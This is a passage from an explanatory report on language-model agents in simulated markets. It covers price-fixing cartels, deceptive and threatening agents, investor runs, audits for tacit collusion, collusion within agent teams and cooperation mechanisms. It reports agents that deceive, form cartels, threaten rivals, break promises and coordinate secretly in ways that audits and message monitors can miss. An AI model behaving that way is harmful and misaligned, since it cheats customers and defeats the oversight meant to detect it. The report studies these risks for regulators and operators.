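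Training appears to have been part of the cause. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it dropped the training for Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the cartels and related behaviour then disappeared. Andon Labs found that the deception disappeared but that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one run it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after making a deal, and it often threatened rivals with a price war if they broke one.

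Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. In the single-player version of the test, at the highest reasoning setting, it finished the simulated year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7, and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. Some of the fall in price-fixing may therefore reflect weaker commercial skills. The two models may also differ in other ways, which makes it hard to attribute the change to one part of the training.

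The improvement did not carry over to the next model Andon Labs described. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, its written reasoning was mostly about the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics. If Opus 4.8's written reasoning is accurate, the model might collude in a real market where it saw little chance of a penalty. But it also often recognised that it was in a simulation, and it might behave better when real customers would lose money, so the simulation cannot show how it would act in a real market.

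Agents also break price-fixing agreements they have made. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

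A seller that has agreed to fix prices can earn more by breaking the agreement. Suppose a drink costs $1.50 wholesale and customers buy from the cheapest machine. Three sellers that all charge $2.15 split the customers, so each earns an average of about 22 cents per customer. If one of them drops its price to $2.14, it gets every customer and earns 64 cents from each. Until its rivals respond, though, this does little for customers, who save one cent and still pay 64 cents more than the wholesale price.

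### Markets in which sellers use different models

Most of these experiments used one model for every seller, and copies of a model tend to act alike. Real competitors may buy from different AI companies. Lee tested whether mixing models from different companies protects customers, using the cheapest models from four providers with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Four sellers played 200 rounds without exchanging messages, and each combination of models played 20 games. The table shows average prices for the last 50 rounds and the number of games in which prices settled. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

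| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Games that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
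| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The GPT market has the lowest index and the highest price. Its agents' notes contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to the other sellers, and prices drifted above the monopoly level in most games.

Using different models did not reliably help customers. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one seller of each model was the most competitive in the table. Lee calls the difference between this market and the single-model average significant, but with seven mixed markets tested, a gap this large would appear by chance in at least one of them about 12% of the time. A regulator should not assume that customers are safe because sellers use different suppliers.

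These prices stayed high in a different way from those set by Calvano's programs, which learned to retaliate. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices fell over the first 30 rounds, and then both models almost stopped changing them. After that, they responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five. In four of the 20 all-Gemini games, prices froze at 3.00, their opening level, and each agent earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

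A rival could take advantage of such passivity. In mixed markets, DeepSeek agents tended to earn the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's high opening price kept prices high across the market, and its competitors then charged a few cents less and took its customers. The seller that raises prices first may therefore gain less than those that follow it, which complicates any rule that blames the first mover.

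Passivity and retaliation can produce the same index, but collusion that rests on passivity may collapse when an aggressive competitor enters, while agents that retaliate can make entry unattractive. Lee tested small models with little or no reasoning, and more capable models may respond more actively to undercutting.

### Evidence from petrol stations and other real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Lee notes that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This helps rule out the explanation that the software only helped stations predict demand, since a single adopter should then also have earned more. The pattern fits a change in how the two stations responded to each other.

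Lee also reviews research finding that when some sellers have faster pricing software than others, all of them charge higher prices, and that automatic pricing on Amazon shows patterns consistent with tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang and others in which firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster afterward. Firms choose whether to adopt AI pricing, so some of that difference may come from other traits of the firms that adopt it.

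This evidence does not establish that language models have raised prices in real markets. The experiments with language models have taken place in simulated markets, and the petrol stations adopted their software before modern language models existed. Some large companies, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have since begun to use generative AI for pricing.

### Competitive prices and remedies that worked

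Agents do not always collude, even in the market where Fish and colleagues found high prices. Garra repeated that experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, running each of the two prompts 21 times. With the profit-focused prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the average price was below the competitive level. In Lee's all-DeepSeek markets, half the games ended near the competitive level after a series of one-cent price cuts.

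Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some of them above the competitive level.

The second remedy reduced an agent's profit by the damages it could expect to pay. It draws on a theory by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge affect the price an established cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine does not because it is the same at any price. For example, if a regulator catches 20% of cartels and makes them pay three times the overcharge, each extra dollar taken from customers costs the cartel 60 cents on average. In the experiment, expected damages brought prices under the profit-focused prompt close to the competitive level and left no significant difference between the two prompts.

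The third remedy added a seller that set its prices at random. It had the largest effect, and prices fell below the competitive benchmark for a market with such a seller. But a real firm would have little reason to price at random, so a regulator would need someone to run and pay for the random seller.

A separate 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and others, which Lee describes, used sellers that chose quantities instead of prices. External enforcement reduced collusion, but a prohibition in the prompt did not. Both experiments support changing the agents' incentives over instructing them. Garra's results come from one model and two sellers. Calculating damages in a real market also requires detecting the collusion and estimating the competitive price.

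### When every investor withdraws at once

Agents in a market can also converge on an outcome that hurts all of them. If many investors withdraw from a fund at once, for example, the fund may have to sell its assets at low prices, and those who stay can lose their money. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank (ECB) bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with two kinds of AI investor. Each investor had to decide whether to redeem (cash in) its shares.

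Whether an investor should redeem depends on the fund's economic fundamentals, the conditions that determine what its assets will pay. If these are weak enough, the fund fails whatever investors do. If they are strong enough, it survives even when everyone redeems, so nobody has a reason to redeem. In between, there are two equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Either all investors stay, or all redeem because they expect the others to.

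The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when fundamentals were strong. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Suppose that staying in the fund pays 2 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, while redeeming always pays 1. Staying is the better choice because it pays 1.6 on average. But after one failure, a program with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers its estimate of the value of staying from 1.6 to 0.8. It now rates redeeming higher, and it will not correct its estimate unless it tries staying again.

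The same kind of learning led Calvano's programs to collude profitably, but it left every investor in the fund worse off. Evidence that a learning program coordinates well in one market therefore doesn't show that it will do so in another.

Language-model investors never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. When fundamentals were in the middle range, identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations about one another, and some redeemed while others stayed. The theory they were reasoning from gave them no basis for choosing between two outcomes, so small random differences in their reasoning determined what each one did, even though agents that share a model often act alike.

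Anand and colleagues partly remedied the problem for the language models by giving each investor its own slightly inaccurate information about the fundamentals. An investor with good news could then expect that others had probably received good news too, and the investors' beliefs and actions became more alike. This did not help the Q-learning investors, whose choices depended on past payoffs. It also makes behaviour more predictable but not always safe, because investors who agree that the news is bad will all redeem together.

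The simulation leaves out much of a real market, including people who could override their agents. The researchers also used a language model to identify the investors' beliefs from their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how the investors made their decisions. The simulation's most useful lesson for operators is that two systems with the same goal and information can fail in different ways, so they can learn little about one kind of agent by stress-testing the other.

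### The Bank of England's response

The Bank of England, which oversees British financial stability, treats simultaneous selling as a risk to prepare for. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that its approach to AI was "wait-and-see". Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations, including tests for herding, in which many traders make the same trade at once.

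In *Agents of change*, a speech that June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, said that agents responding in similar ways to the same trigger could make price swings worse during a crisis (Breeden, 2026). She raised the possibility of safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented this as a question for research and did not announce a rule. She also asked whether an agent's goals could include the public interest in a stable market.

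The danger is still mostly a future one. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, finds that trading firms use AI with more autonomy mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work. It warns that this could change if agents outperform older trading models in tests. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, are developing Project Logos, a simulated market in which language models manage investment portfolios. Central banks could use it to study how an agent's design affects herding.

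The ECB researchers also suggest circuit breakers, which halt trading. A halt could help if agents are selling because they see others sell, since it interrupts the chain reaction and gives people time to intervene. It would help less with agents that have learned to expect losses from staying invested, because they would still have reason to sell when trading resumed. If agents can predict a halt, each also has a reason to sell just before it.

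## Auditing a market for collusion

When pricing agents collude without exchanging messages, an auditor has to look for evidence in their prices, their responses to a price cut, or profits that a seller seems to have passed up.

### Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark

The most direct check is whether prices are higher than competition would produce. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example with two sellers whose products cost them 10 and 20 cents. Each buyer values each product at between $0 and $1, with every amount equally likely, and buys the better deal if either is worth its price. When the sellers compete, each setting its most profitable price given the other's, they charge about 50 and 55 cents. By colluding, they could charge about 60 and 66 cents and earn more in total.

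An auditor needs to know both demand and costs to calculate these benchmarks. Suppose the sellers charge 60 and 65 cents, and the auditor believes the first product costs 30 cents to make when it actually costs 10. The auditor would then calculate that the first seller's most profitable price against a rival charging 65 cents is about 62 cents, so its price of 60 would look competitive. A seller under investigation therefore has a reason to overstate its costs.

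The benchmark is also open to dispute. Economists usually use the Nash equilibrium of a single round, as in the collusion index. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that in some specially constructed games, a broad class of learning algorithms does not reach a Nash equilibrium even on average. In such games, a gap between behaviour and the benchmark would not be evidence of collusion.

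### Looking for retaliation

The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as a strategy in which firms reward one another for keeping prices high and punish any firm that cuts them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes this definition alongside an objection from other economists, who argue that high prices harm customers whatever strategy produces them.

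Under Harrington's definition, an auditor can look for punishment after a price cut. Past prices may include few cuts, so testing the pricing programs directly is better. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) assumes that the auditor can freeze two sellers' programs and find out what each would charge after every possible pair of prices. The results form a map in which an arrow leads from each pair of prices to the pair that would follow.

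In the simplest example, each of two sellers can charge a low, middle or high price, which gives nine possible pairs of prices. In a competitive market, all nine pairs lead straight to low prices. In a fully collusive market, only two pairs lead straight to high prices, the one where both sellers already charge high prices and the one where both charge low prices. The other seven lead to a round of low prices first, which is the punishment. The auditor can recognise this punishment from the pattern of which pairs lead to which, without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high.

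Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs that could each choose among 15 prices. Three measures of the map's shape, such as how many routes pass through the same pair of prices, had correlations with the collusion index between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 45% of the variation in the index. The map is therefore more useful for choosing which markets to investigate than for proving collusion.

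The method also misses permanent retaliation, because prices never return to a high level after a cut. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that it classifies as competitive contain a high price protected by the threat of such retaliation.

Mapping the responses of more complex agents could be impractical. With 15 prices and a memory of one round, there are 15² = 225 situations to test, and with a memory of two rounds there are 50,625. A language-model agent may read a much longer history and may respond differently to the same history each time.

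A seller that clearly reacts to a rival's price cut may just be competing, as Dorner points out in *Algorithmic collusion* (2021). In the two-seller example, suppose the rival cuts its price from 65 to 55 cents. The other seller, whose cost is 10 cents, then earns the most that round by charging 50 cents, so ordinary competition is enough to explain a cut from 60 to 50 cents. A cut to 30 cents would give up about a quarter of the profit the seller could have made, which looks much more like punishment. But the auditor needs to know costs and demand to calculate that loss.

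A more basic problem is that prices can stay high without retaliation. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning programs can become locked into high prices without it. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove a similar result for two sellers that each try to increase their own revenue.

For example, two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to $1 and chooses the lower price. One seller ignores its rival and charges either 40 cents or $1, each with equal probability. The other learns from experience. Charging 39 cents would win every sale and earn 39 cents a round, while charging 99 cents wins half the sales and earns an average of 49.5 cents a round, so the learning seller settles on 99 cents. The random seller then earns an average of 20 cents a round, and the buyer pays about 70 cents on average,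 although ordinary competition would push the price close to zero.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' proof covers many such pairings. One seller can use any algorithm that does at least as well in the long run as the best fixed price. The other can use any policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. Both then earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue, and numerical tests suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level.

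### Testing for missed profits

A seller that helps keep prices high usually passes up the immediate profit from undercutting its rivals. Hartline and colleagues' 2024 audit measures this missed profit, which they call calibrated regret and others call swap regret. It is the most a seller could have gained by consistently replacing each price it charged with another, for example charging $12 whenever it had charged $14.

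Let pₜ be the seller's price in round t, c its cost per unit, and xₜ(p) the amount it would have sold at price p given what its rivals charged. Its profit at that price is uₜ(p) = (p − c)xₜ(p). Over T rounds, its regret is

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where σ is a rule that replaces each price with another or leaves it unchanged. A competitive seller's regret should approach zero as it learns.

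Suppose a seller with a cost of $6 charges $10 on quiet days and $14 on busy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The table shows the daily profit it would have made at each price if its rivals' prices had stayed the same.

| Price | Quiet day | Busy day | Average if charged every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $240 (actual) | $440 | $340 |
| $12 | $120 | $540 | $330 |
| $14 | $40 | $480 (actual) | $260 |

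The seller earned an average of $360 a day. No single price would have earned more, so a weaker test based only on fixed prices would not detect a problem. But replacing $14 with $12 would have earned another $60 on half the days, so the seller's regret is $30 a day. Hartline and colleagues show why the weaker test is not enough with a similar example, in which a seller competes for some customers and colludes over others.

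The calculation holds rivals' prices at what they actually were. A colluding seller may be right that charging $12 would have started a price war, but by design, the test does not count that as a reason to charge $14.

In practice, an auditor knows only what the seller sold at the price it actually charged. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, estimate the rest from records of each price, the resulting sales and the probability with which the program chose each price. The audit has four steps:

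1. **Estimate sales at the prices the program sometimes uses.** If a price had a 20% chance and came up, the auditor counts its sales five times to represent the rounds in which it did not.
2. **Fill the gaps pessimistically.** For a price that the program never uses, the auditor assumes the same sales as at the nearest lower price it does use. This can only overstate sales, since raising a price does not attract more buyers.
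3. **Allow for unknown costs.** The auditor calculates regret at every plausible cost and keeps the lowest result.
4. **Compare the result with a threshold,** after adding a margin for sampling error.

The guarantee requires a great deal of data. The formula gives about 2 billion rounds for a seller that chooses evenly among ten prices, with a regret threshold of 1% of the highest price and a 95% confidence level. If the price changed every second, that would take more than 60 years. This is a worst-case figure, and a real audit might need far fewer rounds. Hartline and colleagues recommend the test mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

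Passing the test shows that a seller's prices are consistent with independent competition at some plausible cost. If every seller has low regret at its true cost, the market approaches a competitive equilibrium, but a single seller's pass doesn't show that the market is competitive. In the example with the random seller, the learning seller would pass even though customers paid about 70 cents. The random seller would fail, because every time it charged $1 it could have won the sale by charging 98 cents.

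Uncertainty about costs can let a seller pass an audit it should fail. The 2025 study simulated the market with costs of 10 and 20 cents, using Q-learning programs that usually settled on prices of 60 and 65 cents. After a million rounds, the first seller's estimated regret was about 1.2 cents a round at its true cost, but 0.3 cents at an assumed cost of 30 cents. With a threshold of 0.6 cents, the seller would pass if the auditor considered a cost of 30 cents plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry and requiring software vendors to record the costs that sellers enter.

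A pass also applies only to the prices in the record. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes the audit if the coin selects the competitive one.

A program can fail the audit without colluding, because a program that sets prices badly also has high regret. The GPT agents in Lee's experiment, which lost profit by overpricing, would probably fail. Hartline still argues in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) that the law should require low regret, since any seller can achieve it whatever its rivals do.

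### Collusion that price audits miss

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) shows that bidders in an auction can collude while each one's bids, viewed alone, look exactly like those of an honest competitor. Only the relationship between the bids changes. The seller receives the highest bid, which tends to be lower when bids rise and fall together. For example, if two bids each range evenly from 0 to 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when the bids are independent and 1/2 when they always match.

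A test that compares one bidder's history with a competitive benchmark cannot detect this collusion, however much data it uses. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders, it will also flag 5% of colluding ones. Xu and colleagues argue that regret tests can miss this collusion too, because unexplained variation in honest bids already produces some regret in real markets.

Researchers tested whether language-model agents' bids move together even when the agents don't communicate. They ran 20 models from 19 developers, each with three prompts, in simulated auctions. After they removed the variation that an auditor could explain from public information, the correlation between the bids of two agents using the same model was 0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078), compared with 0.0001 for agents using different models. The same-model correlation fell as the researchers made the models' outputs more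 random.

An auditor could compare bidders with one another instead, but honest bidders' bids may also be correlated. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders over 24 days in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain. To limit false alarms to 5% of apparently honest pairs, a screen could flag only correlations above a threshold, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 depending on how the researchers removed pairs that might share an operator. Collecting more data does not lower this threshold. They estimate that five colluding bidders could take between 4.6% and 10.6% of sellers' revenue without being flagged, depending on the screen.

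These losses are not an estimate of the losses language models would cause. The Ethereum bidders do not use language models, and a correlation of 0.053 is about a tenth of the lowest threshold.

Many of the closely matched Ethereum bidders were the same operator lawfully using several names. Xu and colleagues therefore propose counting a market's independent decision-makers, without trying to determine which ones are conspiring. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares, which equals 1 for a monopoly. Counting 40 bidding identities separately gave an index of 0.066, equivalent to about 15 equal competitors. Grouping them under 23 operators raised the index by 247.5% to 0.228, equivalent to between four and five equal competitors. Adding groups inferred from similar bidding brought the increase over the original index to 324.5%.

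The count covers one day and relies on ownership labels available only for bidders that have won an auction. A similar count of language-model agents would require records of who operates each agent and which model it uses.

Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that agents' stated reasoning is not enough to rule out collusion, so reading it cannot replace these checks.

### Collusion inside a team

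Rival sellers have no common goal against which to measure their behaviour, but a team of agents often does. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, use that goal to detect members who work together against the rest of the team. Their simulated teams assign software tasks, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings, and the experimenters can score every combination of actions. The team's loss is

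loss = F(x\*) − F(x),

where F is the team's score, x is what the agents did and x\* is the best combination available. A group of agents counts as collusive if its choices cause a loss of at least a chosen amount. Because agents also lose points through incompetence, the experimenters can use the same team's normal performance as the reference instead of the best possible score.

To see who gained, the audit measures how many more points each agent could have earned by taking its best action, given what everyone else did. If members of the suspected group missed out on an average of 5 points each and the others missed out on 20, the group's advantage is 15 points.

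The main experiment gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. That count alone is weak evidence, because if a rise and a fall were equally likely for each model, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. When the experimenters told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

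A separate language model rated the pair's messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The rating rose by at least one point for two models without the instruction and for 15 with it. Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then acted normally, while others gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. An auditor therefore needs to check both messages and actions.

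In the hospital simulation, colluding groups achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent in charge of shared resources than when they contained only ordinary departments. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion.

Nakamura and colleagues' method requires a clearly defined team goal and an auditor who already knows which agents to suspect. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so its effects may not have been due to secrecy.

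### What competition law requires

Under the prevailing interpretation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, collusion is illegal only if there is an agreement between competitors. High prices and missed profits are not enough to establish a violation. Hartline and colleagues cite a 1993 Supreme Court decision that described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but they need more than parallel prices. One practical reason is that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

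*Learning to Charge More* concludes that high prices set by autonomous programs that never communicate are generally lawful in the United States. In the vending simulations, some agents emailed each other about minimum prices, so they would raise a different legal question from agents that only watched public prices, even if customers paid the same.

In the best-known US case, the Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords used its rent-setting software to share confidential data and align their rents. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, which needs court approval. It would bar the software from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and would allow training on such data only once it was at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. The settlement would not limit the rents themselves.

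San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024, California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in January 2025 would restrict them nationally. Hartline and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a ban on all implicit exchange of information would be counterproductive. An algorithm that learns from a market responds to its rivals' behaviour, and they prove that in some games it cannot learn well without generating useful information. The proof relies on worst-case games, so it does not show how often a ban would harm ordinary markets. Hartline and colleagues recommend statistical tests of outcomes, legal protection for algorithms that pass, and closer scrutiny of vendors that serve several competitors.

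British law covers agreements and "concerted practices", a broader category that can include indirect exchanges of information through a software supplier. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on pricing agents. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes four situations: firms use software to carry out an existing agreement, share information through a common supplier, adopt programs that react predictably to one another, or deploy AI that learns to coordinate on its own. If there is no agreement to prove, the CMA may still be able to act through a market investigation, which can lead to remedies without a finding that firms reached an understanding.

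Two days before the guidance, the CMA opened an investigation into whether hotels had used algorithms to share information. A memo by the law firm Paul Weiss describes it as the regulator's first substantial enforcement action of this kind. Opening an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law. The memo also reports that the European Commission has several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing, and that a 2024 law lets the CMA test companies' algorithms directly. This power could give the CMA the access it needs to look for retaliation.

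Operators remain responsible for what their agents do. According to Paul Weiss, the CMA holds businesses fully accountable for conduct carried out through algorithms. British companies can be fined up to 10% of annual turnover, and individuals can be disqualified as directors or convicted of a crime. Software suppliers can also be liable if they help competitors exchange sensitive information.

The CMA advises businesses to keep competitors' confidential data out of their pricing, check how suppliers use data, and test whether rewording a prompt changes an agent's behaviour. It also suggests explicitly instructing agents not to collude. Businesses that do so should still audit the resulting prices, since such instructions had limited effect in the experiments described earlier.

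## Changing the rules so that cooperation pays

An operator's instructions affect only its own agent, so the other agents still have the same reasons to defect. A cooperation mechanism is a rule or service that changes the interaction so that cooperation can be stable even among agents that care only about their own payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four such mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. All four leave the agents free to defect, and none adds money from outside.

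### How each mechanism works

In the battery example, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. When the same two agents play repeatedly, each can retaliate if the other defects. This threat is enough to sustain cooperation when the chance of another night is at least 0.5.

Reputation extends the threat to agents that keep changing partners. Each new partner sees an agent's record and refuses to cooperate with a known defector. Suppose a partner sees the record with probability q and otherwise cooperates. An agent that always defects then averages

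1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

per round. If every partner sees the record, the defector gets 1. If only half do, it gets 3, as much as an honest cooperator, so the system deters nobody.

The record also needs to include the context of each defection, because otherwise an agent that defects to punish a cheat looks like a cheat itself. Under one rule that solves this, every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing, so an agent that punishes a cheat keeps its good standing. To apply the rule, a partner has to know whom the agent defected against and what that opponent had done before.

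In mediation, each agent can let a trusted third party choose for it. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows A's payoff.

| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates on its own | B defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate on its own | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect on its own | 1 | 5 | 1 |

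Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is the best choice if B delegates. Two agents that reason this way both delegate and get 3 each.

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both agents sign an agreement that an agent that defects pays the other 3. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
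| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better for A whatever B does. It earns A 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 3 instead of 1 if B defects. Any payment above 2 has this effect, because a lone defector then keeps less than 3 and its victim receives more than 1.

Mistakes also do less damage under a contract than under permanent retaliation. If the meter wrongly reports a heavy draw, one company pays the other 3 and cooperation continues the next night.

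### The CoopEval comparison

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. If every player prefers an outcome a to a Nash equilibrium s\* of the original game, so that uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s\*) for each player i, then each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players receive the payoffs of a. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation uses the fuller kind of record. In the proofs, everyone plays a under the threat that if anyone departs from the plan, everyone returns to s\*. However, the mechanisms still have bad equilibria. For example, if every other agent refuses to sign a contract, one agent's signature changes nothing.

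The experiment tested whether language models find the good equilibrium. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was told to maximise its own points and made more than 8,500 decisions against every combination of partners.

The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gains 2 more and the other loses 2, so each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

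For mediation and contracts, each agent wrote and proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal. Under repetition and reputation, agents saw the last three rounds and knew there was an 80% chance of another round.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games are the reported payoffs converted to this scale.

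| Mechanism | Average | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | – |
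| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.999 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts do almost equally well. The advantage of contracts comes mostly from the public goods game, where an agent deals with two others at once. Once everyone has signed a good contract, an agent can work out that cooperating is in its interest without predicting what the others will do.

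Mediation scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was best but then chose an action at random to "stay unpredictable".

The average payoff across agents can also be high when the split is unfair. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each agent gets under full cooperation. These figures varied widely between repeats, but they show why an operator should check its own agent's payoff as well as the group average.

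### Changing partners and selecting winners

Cooperation fell by almost half when agents changed partners every round, even though they could see each new partner's record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that free-riding seems easier to get away with among strangers, and that a few defectors can make interactions worse for everyone. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in the models' written reasoning for 58% of these decisions. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini models defected in at least half of its first rounds, before any player had a record.

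Other results suggest that the models did not use reputations as the theory assumes. They cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. The fuller record, which in theory is needed to tell punishment from cheating, reduced cooperation, possibly because the models handle long histories badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler record, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although theory predicts that a longer future should help. Publishing agents' records therefore may not make them cooperate.

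The last column of the table shows the estimated effect of operators switching to more successful models. The calculation starts with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increases the share of those that earn more. Without a mechanism, the agents that cooperate disappear and everyone's payoff falls. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the agents that handle the mechanism badly disappear, and cooperation becomes almost complete. The models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to earn points for themselves, which is consistent with these results.

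But the calculation only reweighted the results of games already played, so no model learned anything during it. Real operators could also introduce a new agent built to exploit the survivors. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test specially trained agents or games with several moves. They ran each combination only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match. Their contracts also took effect perfectly and used points that agents could transfer freely, conditions that will not always hold.

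### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) tested contracts in a game where one agent often has to give something up before it benefits. Two agents move across a board of red and blue squares, and entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. Apart from two green chips for the start and finish, one agent has only red chips and the other only blue. An agent that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that fails scores nothing.

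The agents could promise to pay for each other's future moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. On average, the agents broke 32% of their promises, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a binding contract before the game. The researchers tested six models, each against a copy of itself, on 80 boards.

| Contract | Share of highest joint score | Both agents finished |
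|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Payments for particular squares, written as code | 89% | 79% |
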